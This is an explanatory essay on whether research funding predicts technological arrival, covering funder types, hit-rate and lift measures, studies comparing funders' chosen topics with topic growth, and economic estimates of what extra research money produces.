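# Does research funding predict which technologies arrive?

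## What would it mean for funding to predict a technology?

Technology forecasters estimate which technologies people will invent or adopt, and by when. One indicator they use is research funding, the money that public agencies, companies and investors put into a topic. Governments publish much of their research spending, the press reports many private investments, and funding often comes years before a product exists. A forecaster who sees several agencies start large programmes on a new kind of battery may take this as an early sign that the battery is coming.

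A few famous cases can't show whether that inference is sound. To test it, we need to define whose funding counts and what it means for a technology to arrive, and estimate how often technologies arrive without that funding.

### Four kinds of funder

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research, founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It runs no laboratories. About 100 programme managers, most of whom stay for three to five years, give contracts to firms and universities. The agency usually pays for a project for three to five years, long enough to learn whether the idea is feasible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Managers set milestones before a project starts and can stop it if it misses them. DARPA's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $4.322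 billion. The agency aims at proof of concept and leaves commercial use to partners, a handover it calls "transition".

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for basic research in science and engineering outside medicine, mostly at universities. Researchers propose projects and other scientists review them. According to the NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request*, the foundation had $8.826 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, assessed 43,532 proposals and made 8,377 competitive awards. DARPA's managers may ignore peer review, but the NSF's generally follow their panels' rankings, so NSF money reflects what researchers want to work on at least as much as what officials think will succeed.

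The European Union funds research through multi-year budgets called framework programmes. The current one, Horizon Europe, has about €93.5 billion for 2021–2027, according to the European Commission's *What is Horizon Europe?* Most of its collaborative projects need a consortium of at least three independent institutions from three countries, according to BayFOR's *Participation in Horizon Europe*. The EU also runs "flagships", very large projects that last around ten years. In 2013 it chose two from six candidates, one on graphene and one on the human brain. *Flagships of Science*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, gave their planned size as up to €1 billion over ten years.

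A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, university endowments and rich individuals, buys shares in young companies, and hopes to sell those shares at a large profit years later. It expects most of the companies to return little and a few to make up for them. It invests in companies, and only indirectly in technologies. Much of what outsiders know about the amounts invested comes from press releases and databases that collect those releases.

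A funding flow is the money that a funder commits to a topic or technology over time, which can differ greatly from the amounts authorised or requested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), an earlier Congress had authorised $17.8 billion for the NSF for the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration then requested $3.9 billion. The final budget was $8.75 billion, according to AIMBE (2026), a biomedical engineering institute that campaigns for more NSF money. A forecaster who relied on the authorised amount would have expected a boom, and one who relied on the request would have expected a collapse, though neither figure had much to do with the prospects of any technology.

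### Three levels of arrival

There is no agreed point at which a technology has arrived. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015) reviewed the definitions in use in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* and found no consensus. The dictionaries they consulted differ on whether something that "emerges" must become prominent or only has to exist. Forecasts go wrong on this point, so it helps to distinguish three levels. A technology is *demonstrated* when somebody shows that it works, *sold* when customers can buy it, and *in wide use* when a large share of the people who could use it do.

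A technology's first demonstration, first sale and wide use can be many years apart, as they were for the handheld mobile phone. Martin Cooper, a Motorola engineer, made a call on one from a New York street in April 1973. The US regulator approved Motorola's first commercial model, priced at nearly $4,000, in September 1983. By 2000, about half of American adults owned a mobile phone. A forecast in the summer of 1973 that the mobile phone would "arrive within ten years" was therefore already right about the demonstration, wrong by a few months about the sale, and wrong by nearly two decades about wide use.

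The gap between a technology's demonstration and its first sales is sometimes short. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, gives the dates for sofosbuvir, a drug that cures hepatitis C. Its pivotal trials appeared in April and May 2013, with cure rates above 90%, and the US regulator approved it that December. First sales came well under a year after the demonstration, so we can't convert one level into another by adding a fixed number of years.

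Whether funding predicts a technology also depends on which use of the technology is meant. Rotolo and his co-authors describe how radio began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, then carried messages to lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, and only later carried voices. Radio arrived as a measuring instrument well before it arrived as broadcasting, and funding for the instrument would have been a poor guide to broadcasting.

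The lead time, which is the time between a funding signal and the arrival, also depends on the level. On 21 November 2011 the drug company Gilead announced that it would buy Pharmasset, the small firm that had developed sofosbuvir. If the purchase is taken as the signal, the lead time was about seventeen months to the trial results and about two years to the drug going on sale.

### Why money and arrival can go together

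If well-funded technologies do arrive more often than others, there are three possible reasons, and a forecaster should care a lot about which one is correct.

The most obvious reason funding might predict a technology is that money causes progress, by paying for staff, equipment and failed attempts that nobody would otherwise have funded. Where this is the main reason, funding figures can signal a technology years ahead, because research takes years and the budget is visible at the start. Later figures are also useful, because a budget cut is a reason to expect the technology later, or not at all.

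Funders may also know something that others do not. DARPA's managers come from universities and industry, and they travel to conferences and workshops to keep up with their fields. A chapter of *The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays about the agency, describes it as "very successful at picking good problems", meaning problems that matter and that a programme can solve with the time and money it has. If that is right, a grant is useful as the opinion of a well-informed judge, and its size hardly matters. A small grant from a funder who chooses well would be better evidence than a large one from a funder who does not. A forecaster who talks to the same researchers learns nothing from the grant. For others, it gives advance notice only while the funder knows more than they do, which might be several years in an obscure field and no time at all in a fashionable one.

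Money may also follow progress that anyone can already see. A prototype works, newspapers write about it, and investors and agencies then fund the technology. The correlation between funding and success can be very strong, but this funding doesn't predict the demonstration, because the demonstration came first. It can still help predict the later levels, sale and wide use, because it may come years before them. It may well help cause them too, since factories cost money.

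Most real cases mix the three explanations. By July 2011 PubMed, the main index of medical literature, already held eight records on sofosbuvir under its code name. When Gilead later bought the drug, it was therefore following progress that a careful reader could have found. It may also have judged that progress better than most readers did, and it then took the drug through its final trials. One purchase cannot separate these explanations, but dates can rule some of them out, because money that comes after a demonstration cannot have caused it.

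### An invented example

In an invented example, a funder backs 100 technologies from a list of 1,000 candidates. Fifteen years later, 20 of the 1,000 are on sale, including 8 that the funder backed.

| | On sale after 15 years | Not on sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Not funded | 12 | 888 | 900 |
| All candidates | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all candidates that succeed, funded or not (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). The *hit rate* is the share of funded candidates that succeed (8 of 100, or 8%). The *lift* is the hit rate divided by the base rate (here 4). A lift of 1 would mean the funder's choices give the forecaster no information. *Coverage* is the share of all successes that had been funded beforehand (8 of 20, or 40%).

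This funder chooses much better than chance. A random selection of 100 candidates would contain about 2 successes on average, and would contain 8 or more less than once in a thousand tries. Even so, a forecaster who predicted that everything the funder backed would arrive would be wrong about 92 of the 100 candidates and would miss 12 of the 20 technologies that did arrive. The funder's choices justify raising the estimated chance of success from 2% to 8% for a funded candidate and lowering it to about 1.3% for an unfunded one. That may be very useful to an investor who can earn fifty times the stake on a success, but of little use to a ministry that wants a list of technologies to prepare for.

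Neither hit rate nor coverage is enough on its own. A funder that backed all 1,000 candidates would have a coverage of 100% but a lift of 1. A funder that backed 10 candidates and saw one succeed would have a lift of 5, higher than that of the funder in the table, but 10 candidates picked at random would include at least one success almost one time in five.

Suppose a historian writes about the funder after the fifteen years, when its 8 successes are well known and its 92 failures are forgotten. The historian can truthfully write that the agency funded two in five of the period's new technologies, and readers will conclude that its funding predicts technologies well. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging funders only by their remembered successes. It can make a funder appear to have predictive power when it has none. A funder that chose 400 of the 1,000 candidates at random would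 also expect 8 successes and a coverage of 40%, so the historian could write the same account of it, even though its lift would be 1 rather than 4.

DARPA's description of itself lists stealth aircraft technology, precision weapons, the internet, automated voice recognition and early investments in mRNA vaccines, adds "Our results speak for themselves", and mentions no failures. The Congressional Research Service describes some. In the 1970s DARPA paid for research on telepathy and psychokinesis as means of espionage. It also worked on a "mechanical elephant" for the jungles of Vietnam, which a director of the agency called a "damn fool" project. In 2011 its Falcon hypersonic vehicle exploded nine minutes into a test flight planned for thirty, and in 2020 it closed a rocket-launch competition without a winner. These examples help correct DARPA's one-sided account, but a hit rate can't be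 calculated from selected successes or failures. It requires a count of every programme, including the many that were neither famous nor ridiculous.

The base rate is even harder to establish, because nobody keeps a list of all the technologies that might have arrived. Whoever runs the test has to choose the candidates, and that choice can decide the result. Gracia, who studied biomedical research topics, counted a topic as a success if its yearly publications tripled within three years and reached at least 100. About one in 70 of all the topics he tracked succeeded, compared with about one in five in the narrower group from which his own detection method made its picks. A funder with a hit rate of 20% would therefore have a lift of about 14 against the first group but about 1 against the second. The eight real funders he examined had lifts between 1.03 and 1.73 against the narrower group,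 which is the harder test.

Lift also doesn't explain why funding and arrivals are correlated. The funder in the table could have reached a lift of 4 by paying for the decisive work, by choosing well, or by waiting to fund until 8 of the prototypes clearly worked.

### Whether, when, and who

People who say that funding predicts technology often mix up separate questions. The table shows only whether a technology will arrive, and it can do that only because it sets a fifteen-year deadline. Without the deadline, the 980 candidates in the "Not on sale" column would count as pending rather than failed, and a forecast that they would arrive could never be proved wrong.

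Forecasting when a technology will arrive is harder than forecasting whether it will. DARPA's three to five years is the length of a programme, chosen in advance by people who want quick answers, not an estimate of how long the technology needs. A field can also receive steady funding for decades and then deliver within a year or two, in which case the funding would have predicted that the technology would arrive but not when.

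Which firm will build a technology matters mostly to investors. Motorola made the first handheld mobile phone call, but by the end of 1998 Nokia was selling more phones. Pharmasset developed sofosbuvir, and Gilead sold it. If twenty young firms work on the same device and one succeeds, the venture capitalists behind the other nineteen lose their money even though they were right that the technology would arrive. A public funder can also be right about a technology that a firm it never supported brings to market.

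### Plain and conditional forecasts

A plain forecast gives the chance that something will happen, all things considered: there is a 29% chance that this battery will be on sale by 2040. A conditional forecast gives the chance on an assumption: if governments spend $10 billion on it, the chance is 50%, and if they do not, it is 15%. The two fit together by simple arithmetic. If the forecaster thinks it 40% likely that governments will spend the money, the plain forecast is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%. (These numbers are invented too.)

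Making the plain forecast means forecasting the money too, which is often the more political half of the job. In November 2026 a European Parliament committee backed €200 billion for the EU's 2028–2034 research programme, where the Commission had proposed €175 billion (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). A conditional forecast avoids that problem by taking the spending as given, but it can only be checked if the spending happens, so the 50% can't be judged right or wrong if governments never find the $10 billion.

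In the invented table, 8% of the funded candidates arrived and 1.3% of the others, but this doesn't show that funding a neglected candidate would raise its chance from 1.3% to 8%. The funder may have merely chosen candidates that were already more likely to arrive, in which case moving its money to a rejected candidate would barely change that candidate's chance. The lift is enough to forecast which candidates will arrive, whatever explains it, but forecasting what more spending would bring requires evidence that spending causes progress.

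## Do the research topics with the most grants grow the most?

Because there is no list of candidate technologies, the largest tests of funding use research topics instead. Databases hold tens of millions of papers, so a topic's growth can be measured by counting its papers each year. A growing topic has not necessarily produced a working technology. Two studies have compared grants with the actual or forecast growth of topics. In both, the topics that funders favoured did only slightly better than the rest, but the funding records had large gaps, which could hide part of a real connection.

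### What funding records leave out

Rotolo and colleagues saw funding data as a promising early sign of a new technology. Papers and patents take time to appear, so a field's growth might show up first in its funding. They also suggested that large investments could mean that funders expect a large impact, and that heavy public funding with little private money could mean that a field's future is still uncertain. They left these ideas for later research to test.

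A forecaster can get funding data from funders' own databases or from the acknowledgements in published papers, where researchers name their funders. The databases list grants with their dates and often their amounts, but they come mostly from large agencies and charities. They leave out many small funders, and small funders may matter most when a field is young. Acknowledgements cover a wider range of funders but give no amounts. Most classified military research appears in neither source.

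Databases of funding acknowledgements contain many errors. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read the acknowledgements of 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and compared them with two databases. Web of Science, a commercial index, identified about 93% of the papers that thanked a funder, while PubMed identified fewer than half. Web of Science listed the funders wrongly in about 32% of cases, and PubMed in about 75%.

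Authors also differ in how often they name their funders. In earlier studies that Grassano and his co-authors collected, 94% of papers in the biology journal *Cell* named a funder, against 3% in the philosophy journal *Mind*. That gap partly reflects a real difference in funding, because philosophy research costs little. But 70% of Chinese papers named a funder against 33% of Italian ones, and Australian researchers named the medical research council that funded them in only 75% of the resulting papers. Authors may also leave out money from their own institutions, according to *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023).

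Company spending is even harder to see. ITIF (2025), a think tank in Washington, summarises a count by Chandra and colleagues of what drug and biotechnology companies spent on research in 2021. Most estimates are based on surveys of listed companies that already sell medicines. When the researchers added private firms and firms with nothing yet on sale, they got a total of $276 billion, 170% above the usual estimates, which implies that those were around $100 billion. Forecasters would most like to see spending by the missing kinds of firm, such as Pharmasset, which developed sofosbuvir. Hopkins and Siepel (2013), in *Just how difficult can it be counting up R&D funding*, used biotechnology as their test case and found "endemic weaknesses" in data from both public and private sources.

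Changes in labels can also distort grant counts. When a topic becomes fashionable, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work in its terms. Rotolo and his co-authors give nanotechnology as an example. A government will fund it only if officials believe it is a single field, so its supporters gain by presenting it as one, even if others see a miscellaneous collection of materials research under a new name. A forecaster who counts grants with "nanotechnology" in the title could then see a boom in funding that is partly relabelled work. Renaming can also hide grants. Wellcome, a British medical charity, funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before biologists renamed it *Clostridioides difficile*, so a search for the new name misses the older grants.

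### Eight funders under one rule

Gracia tested eight funders on biomedical topics, using a rule that he says he wrote before measuring anything. He started from a list of candidate topics on 30 June of each year from 2017 to 2022. He compared the number of papers on each topic three calendar years later with the number in the year before the list. For the June 2019 list, he compared 2022 with 2018. As before, a topic succeeded if its count at least tripled and reached 100 papers, and failed if its count fell by 30% or more. Most candidates did neither.

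The four European funders were Wellcome, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the British government's research funder), the European Commission, and the ANR, France's national research agency. The American ones were the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the NSF, the Gates Foundation, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a charity founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Gracia's software searched the titles and descriptions of their grants since 2010 for the exact name of each candidate topic. For each funder and year, he then took the topics named in the most grants, up to twenty. He ignored the size of the grants, so a $50,000 grant counted as much as a $5 million one.

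| Funder | Topics judged | Succeeded | Lift | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 120 | 35.8% | 1.6 | 10.0% |
| UKRI | 120 | 35.8% | 1.6 | 14.2% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 46 | 34.8% | 1.6 | 21.7% |
| Wellcome | 111 | 28.8% | 1.3 | 15.3% |
| ANR | 113 | 27.4% | 1.2 | 20.4% |
| NSF | 120 | 25.8% | 1.2 | 16.7% |
| NIH | 120 | 20.8% | 0.9 | 14.2% |
| Gates Foundation | 106 | 20.8% | 0.9 | 18.9% |
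| Random candidates | 120 | 22.3% | 1.0 | 12.6% |

Of the European Commission's 120 most-granted topics, 43 (35.8%) succeeded and 77 did not. (A topic that made the list in several years counts each time.) A random draw of 120 from the candidates would average about 27 successes (22.3%), so the Commission's lift is 35.8 divided by 22.3, or about 1.6. The 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from 27.8% to 44.7%, so the lift is probably between 1.2 and 2.0. The Commission and UKRI seem to have done better than chance. For the NIH, the NSF, Wellcome, the ANR and the Gates Foundation, the interval includes the chance rate, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's sample is very small.

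The topics with the most grants shrank less often than random candidate topics at only one funder, the Commission. At the ANR and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, about one in five of them shrank. Some of the Initiative's shrinking topics were COVID-19 topics that appeared in its education and community grants.

The table compares funders' choices with Gracia's narrower group of candidates, whose success rate was already about sixteen times that of all the topics he tracked. It therefore shows how well funders choose among topics that already look lively. Grants might be more useful to a forecaster if they also help separate lively topics from the rest, but Gracia does not report how the funders' choices compared with all topics.

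### Early grants

Many of the grants came early. Gracia took 63 successful topics that his program for spotting rising topics had picked out, and looked for the first grant that named each one. NIH grants had named 56 of them before the program listed them, UKRI grants 48, Commission grants 46 and Wellcome grants 23. When the grant came first, the median lead was 58 months at the NIH, 48 at UKRI, 43 at Wellcome and 29 at the Commission. These medians leave out every topic that a funder reached late or never, so they make the funders look faster than they were. The lead is also measured to when the program listed the topic, not to when a treatment or device worked.

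Gracia first estimated the NIH's lead at 88 months. He had dated each project by its first year but searched descriptions that researchers wrote at later renewals, so a topic that first appeared in a 2020 renewal could count as funded in 2010. Correcting this error cut the lead by 30 months.

NIH grants had named 89% of the 63 successes in advance. But candidates named in at least one NIH grant succeeded 20.8% of the time, against 20.2% for all candidates, a lift of 1.03. The NIH funds so much of biomedicine that a mention in one of its grants barely helps a forecaster predict which candidates will succeed.

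Candidates first funded very early succeeded less often than those first funded recently. Among the candidates that Wellcome funded, 31.9% succeeded when the first grant was less than two years old, 28.6% when it was two to five years old, and only 18.2% when it was five years old or more, slightly below the rate for all candidates. The gap is close to what chance could produce, though the oldest grants also did worst at the NIH, the Commission and the NSF. Part of the gap may arise because a topic's name is often unsettled five years ahead, so an early grant may use it in another sense. Gracia also compared the date of Wellcome's first grant with the year in which each topic first appeared in papers. The success rate was 21.4% when the first grant came before the first papers, 33.3% when it came in the topic's first two years, and 22.2% when it came later.

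UKRI's grants predicted success best when Gracia counted only those from the previous 24 months. On that measure, 44.2% of the topics UKRI favoured succeeded, about twice the base rate. We would expect this if funders mostly respond to progress that specialists can already see. American officials describe their work in a similar way. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) cites a government study of 79 programme managers at seven US agencies, who found new directions mainly through conferences, published papers, workshops and colleagues. None of this shows whether the grants made the topics grow.

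Gracia matches grants to topics by exact name, which misses grants that describe a topic in other words and includes some unrelated ones. One grant counted as a success for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative went to a county that shared its name with a research topic. Nobody has checked a sample of the matches by hand. Such errors usually pull a measured lift towards 1, so the funders may have chosen somewhat better than the table suggests.

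A more basic limit is that the rule measures papers, so a fashionable topic that produces many papers and no treatment counts as a success. In one test, Gracia looked at 125 experimental drugs, of which 16 had failed and 109 had survived. A strong early signal in the literature did not separate the two groups, scoring 0.496 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even a funder with a high lift for growing topics might have none for medicines that reach patients. The study also covers only biomedicine, and three of its six years fall in 2020–2022, when COVID-19 distorted the whole literature.

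Gracia also has a financial stake in Loxyn, a company that sells his detector's lists, and the study compares those lists with the funders' choices. The detector's topics succeeded 70.8% of the time and failed 2.5% of the time, far better than any funder's. But he developed the detector on the same years, knowing which topics had grown, and its method for choosing the candidates is secret. He says the comparison is not evidence that the detector chooses better than funders do. He has sealed new lists, and the first results are due in early 2029. The comparison between funders and random candidates depends less on the detector's quality, although it still uses the detector's candidates.

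### Forecasting growth without funding data

Gracia identifies topics by name, which causes trouble when a name changes. Other forecasters avoid this by using research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite each other much more than they cite outside papers. Software finds these clusters by mapping citations, so a cluster can show up before researchers have agreed on what to call their subject.

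From 2011 to 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, paid several teams to find emerging fields automatically. Its programme, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), relied on the text of papers and patents. To judge such forecasts, researchers use a measure called the critical success index:

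critical success index = correct forecasts ÷ (correct forecasts + false alarms + misses)

The index leaves out the thousands of clusters that a forecaster correctly left off the list, since including them would make almost any forecast look accurate. According to Gracia, FUSE produced a threshold of 25%. Suppose that 100 clusters will grow exceptionally and a forecaster names 100, of which 40 are right. That gives 60 false alarms and 60 misses, so the index is 40 ÷ (40 + 60 + 60), or 25%. A forecaster could therefore meet the threshold even if most of the clusters they named were wrong. Even so, according to Murdick and Klavans, none of the FUSE teams fully met the programme's accuracy requirements while it ran.

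Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, made hundreds of thousands of three-year forecasts for past periods. The forecasts beat the FUSE benchmarks in six of nine major fields of science and met them in 10 of 11 computing disciplines. Later work by Boyack and Klavans met the benchmarks in most fields. Most of the gain came from better clusters, and less came from better predictors.

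The 2020 method defines exceptional growth as a rise of at least 8% a year, for three years, in a cluster's share of the world's papers. That amounts to about 26% in total. The forecast combines four features of each cluster:

score = 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.292 × closeness to peak + 0.113 × papers in top journals + 0.1 × youth of references

The features are put on a common scale so that their weights are comparable. The youth of a cluster's papers is the average of 1/(age + 1), so a new paper counts as 1 and a four-year-old paper as 0.2. Closeness to peak is higher the more recently the cluster reached its largest share of world output. The third feature uses the number of papers in the 250 most-cited journals and conferences. A cluster scores well if its papers are recent and cite recent work, and if it was at or near its peak when the forecast was made.

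The formula has no funding term, so the method's success shows that papers alone can help predict which topics will grow, at least over three years. Funding data would be worth collecting for this purpose only if they improved those predictions. Neither the 2020 study's formula nor the later comparison of funders tests whether they do.

### Six funders and 161 AI clusters

Rahkovsky and colleagues (2021), including Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, applied the method to artificial intelligence in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They merged four databases, including a large Chinese one, and sorted 104.9 million papers into about 127,000 clusters. In 600 of these clusters, more than half of the papers were about AI. They forecast extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for 161 of those 600, or 26.8%.

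They then used acknowledgements to see which funders were active in those 161 clusters. Funders differ greatly in size and in how often authors thank them, so a funder counted as a contributor to a cluster if its share of the papers there was above its own median share across all 600 clusters. Each lift below is a funder's hit rate divided by 26.8% (161 of 600).

| Funder | Share of its clusters with forecast extreme growth | Lift |
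|---|---|---|
| European Research Council | 36.2% | 1.35 |
| NSF | 35.0% | 1.31 |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 30.7% | 1.15 |
| NIH | 30.0% | 1.12 |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 26.7% | 1.00 |
| European Commission | 21.9% | 0.82 |

Rahkovsky and colleagues concluded that funders supported extreme-growth clusters at a rate only slightly above chance. Their method limits how high that rate can go, because it counts each funder as a contributor to about half of the clusters, or 300. Even a funder active in all 161 extreme-growth clusters would have a hit rate of 54%, which is a lift of 2, or twice the rate expected by chance. Given that limit, the European Research Council's lift of 1.35 is not negligible. But the acknowledgements are too incomplete to support a firm ranking of funders, because 86.9 million of the 104.9 million papers named none.

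The European Commission came last here but joint first in Gracia's table. One study covers AI and the other biomedicine. One measures a funder's share of papers across half of all clusters, and the other looks at the twenty topics that appear in the most grants. Given these differences, neither result supports the claim that the Commission generally chooses well or badly.

Acknowledgements also appear only when research is published, so they show where money went some years earlier. Rahkovsky et al. asked whether funders start the activity in a cluster or "ride an existing wave", and left the question to later work. Growth in AI research as a whole was well under way by 2020, and this comparison cannot show whether funders anticipated it before 2012.

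These hit rates measure agreement with a forecast, which may have been wrong. In tests on three earlier periods, the model's critical success index averaged 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters, below the FUSE threshold. The AI figure ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the clustering software has a random element and drew the AI clusters differently each time. If as many AI clusters grew as the model predicted, an index of 0.19 means that about a third of its picks were right, or roughly 50 of the 161. A funder with a lift of 1.35 against the forecast could therefore easily have a lift of 1 against the clusters that grew.

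The forecast period ended in May 2023, and the results were expected to be visible in the database by late October. There seems to be no published score. Murdick and Klavans reported none for the 161 clusters when they described the development of their models in 2026. An earlier forecast also seems to have gone unscored. The 2020 paper listed ten clusters forecast to grow exceptionally after 2018 and announced that they would be scored once the data for 2021 were available. Gracia looked for that score and did not find it. In September 2026 he also surveyed public sources and found no company or public programme that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics.

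He found one academic exception. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) set their criteria for emerging AI topics using data from 2017–2021, then tested them on data from 2023–2025. Of the topics the criteria picked out, 27% emerged, twice the base rate of 13.5%. The criteria picked out 63% of all the topics that emerged. Their method did not use funding either.

The scores may be missing partly because clusters change over time. Murdick and Klavans describe a 2018 cluster on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images, that split within three years into separate clusters on repairing video, biometric security, video compression and the inner workings of the networks. The top computer-vision cluster in the 2021 forecast was also about these networks. Anyone scoring such a forecast would have to decide whether a cluster that split into four had grown or disappeared. The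 list also included interpretable machine learning, soft robotics and autonomous driving. Crediting the forecast with whichever of these is prominent in 2026 would be survivorship bias, so a fair score needs to include all 161 clusters and the 439 that the model passed over.

Murdick and Klavans have since changed what they forecast. Their 2026 model groups papers that cite the same earlier work into about 100,000 clusters and estimates how many citations each cluster's papers will receive. It explains 67% of the variation between clusters in one period and 73% in another, but those figures come from fitting equations to citations they already had. When they applied the later period's equations to the earlier period, the model explained 60%. They consider this good enough to separate high-impact areas from low-impact ones, but not to forecast individual breakthroughs. The model's 28 inputs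 include publications, citations and numbers of authors, but not funding. They write that research budgets are not directly observable at the scale they need.

Their maps also show that a label such as "battery research" covers many different topics. In 2024 the literature on lithium-ion batteries contained 172 clusters. Chinese researchers published 4.6 times as many papers as American ones and led on the core chemistry, while American work concentrated on narrower areas such as how batteries age in storage. A rise in American battery funding could therefore mean more research on ageing and be of little use for predicting when a new kind of battery will arrive.

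The NSF's Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes programme aims to go beyond counting papers and model how research investment leads to technological results. It faces the same labelling problem. Owen Smith (2024) pointed out that the government's key technology areas match no existing classification of research fields or industries, and that it is difficult to measure the inputs and outputs of even one of them, AI. He wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody could yet do the work needed.

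## How much technology does extra research money produce, and how soon?

Economists have measured how many more patents, or how much more economic output, a given increase in research funding produces on average. Forecasters need that figure whenever a budget changes. They can't get it from past correlations between grants and successes, because funders also give money to work that is already progressing.

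The success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec gave both the US government and drug companies a reason to spend more on cell signalling, the field behind it. Company patents in that field could then rise together with public grants even if the grants had no effect. To isolate the effect of funding, economists look for cases where money went to some fields or firms for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a quirk in the budget rules or a sudden political decision.

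### Accidents in the NIH's budget

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) identifies a quirk in how the NIH funds research. Committees of scientists score applications within one area of science, such as cell signalling. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then ranks its applications by how well they scored relative to others in the same committee, and funds them in that order until the money runs out. Whether an application close to the cut-off gets funded depends largely on chance.

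The researchers' worked example has ten cancer applications near the cut-off, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, each asking for $2 million. If chance decided, each field would expect to get half of the $10 million it requested, or $5 million. Cell signalling wins two grants ($4 million) and tumour physiology wins three ($6 million), so tumour physiology has a windfall of $1 million and cell signalling has a shortfall of the same size. They calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific area and year, using grants from 1980 to 2005, and checked whether companies later took out more patents in the areas that had received windfalls.

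An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 5.3. It covers all company patents in the area, including those that cite no NIH research, so it would be near zero if public money had merely replaced company money. The average area received $41 million and had about 25 related patents, and 10% more money led to about 4% more patents.

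An ordinary comparison of funding and patents gave 3.6 patents per $10 million, which is within the margin of error of the 2.7 estimated from the windfalls. If the NIH had been good at directing money to fields that were about to take off, the ordinary comparison should have given a much higher figure. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH may be unable to tell in advance which areas have the most potential. That fits Gracia's result that topics with NIH grants succeeded about as often as other candidates. NIH money seems to cause progress, but knowing which topics the NIH chose is of little help to a forecaster.

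### Near misses and state top-ups

Officials at the US Department of Energy rank the small firms that apply for its Small Business Innovation Research grants. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell compared firms that ranked just high enough to win with firms that just missed. Her data run from 1995 to 2013, according to her 2019 report for the department. In an early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), she found that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. According to the US National Academies, an award also raised a firm's number of patents, weighted by citations, by at least 30%.

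The grants seem to have helped winners attract investors by giving them money, rather than by serving as a sign of quality. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of cash, and Howell thinks investors' reading of the award as a sign of quality probably doesn't explain it.

Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the department's larger second-stage grants had no measurable effect apart from a small rise in patents. Almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and she found signs that the firms that did apply were the weaker ones. A forecaster who weighted these grants by size would have given the most weight to the least useful ones.

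Howell's comparison covers only the applicants, but other people can also learn from a firm's research. To measure that, Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, used a difference between US states. Some states automatically add money to any federal grant of this kind that a local firm wins, and others don't, so equally successful firms receive different sums depending on their state. Myers and Lanahan used the wording of grants and patents to match the two by technology, so they could count patents by people who had never received a grant.

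For every patent the grant winners produced, others who benefited from the research produced three more. About 60% of these spillovers stayed in the United States. If some of those others were firms that had narrowly missed a grant, Howell's comparison understates what the programme achieved, because the money helped those firms too.

### The space race and the whole economy

After the launch of Sputnik in 1957, the US government spent heavily on space technology for political reasons. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used this sudden spending to test how public research affects manufacturing. They used declassified CIA documents to help identify the industries in each American county that already specialised in space-related technology before the race began. These places stood to receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their general economic prospects. The study followed the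 effects from 1947 to 1992, according to the American Economic Association.

Work by NASA's contractors increased output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but had only a modest effect on the wider economy. Kantor told his employer, Florida State University (2026), that the economic outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume". In 1961 President Kennedy asked for a moon landing before the end of the decade, and the programme achieved it in July 1969.

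The economics writer Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that one programme may not be typical of public research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to measure the effect of public research as a whole. They examined every large change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the Department of Defense, and picked out those that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They then tracked productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

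In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that when a rise in civilian budgets increased the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, productivity did not change for several years. It then climbed slowly and was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. They put the return on civilian research at 140–210%, so each extra dollar in the stock added $1.40 to $2.10 a year to output. An earlier version of the paper put the return at 150–300%. One weakness is that Congress might raise budgets when officials can see a promising technology coming. To limit this problem, Fieldhouse and Mertens adjusted for share prices in high-tech industries, which should rise on the same news, and the result barely changed.

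They found no lasting productivity gain from defence research. Secrecy may slow the spread of this research, and more of the money goes to developing specific products than in civilian research. Any gain may also take more than 15 years to appear. Productivity is a poor measure of military technology anyway, since a stealth aircraft can work as intended without making any business more efficient.

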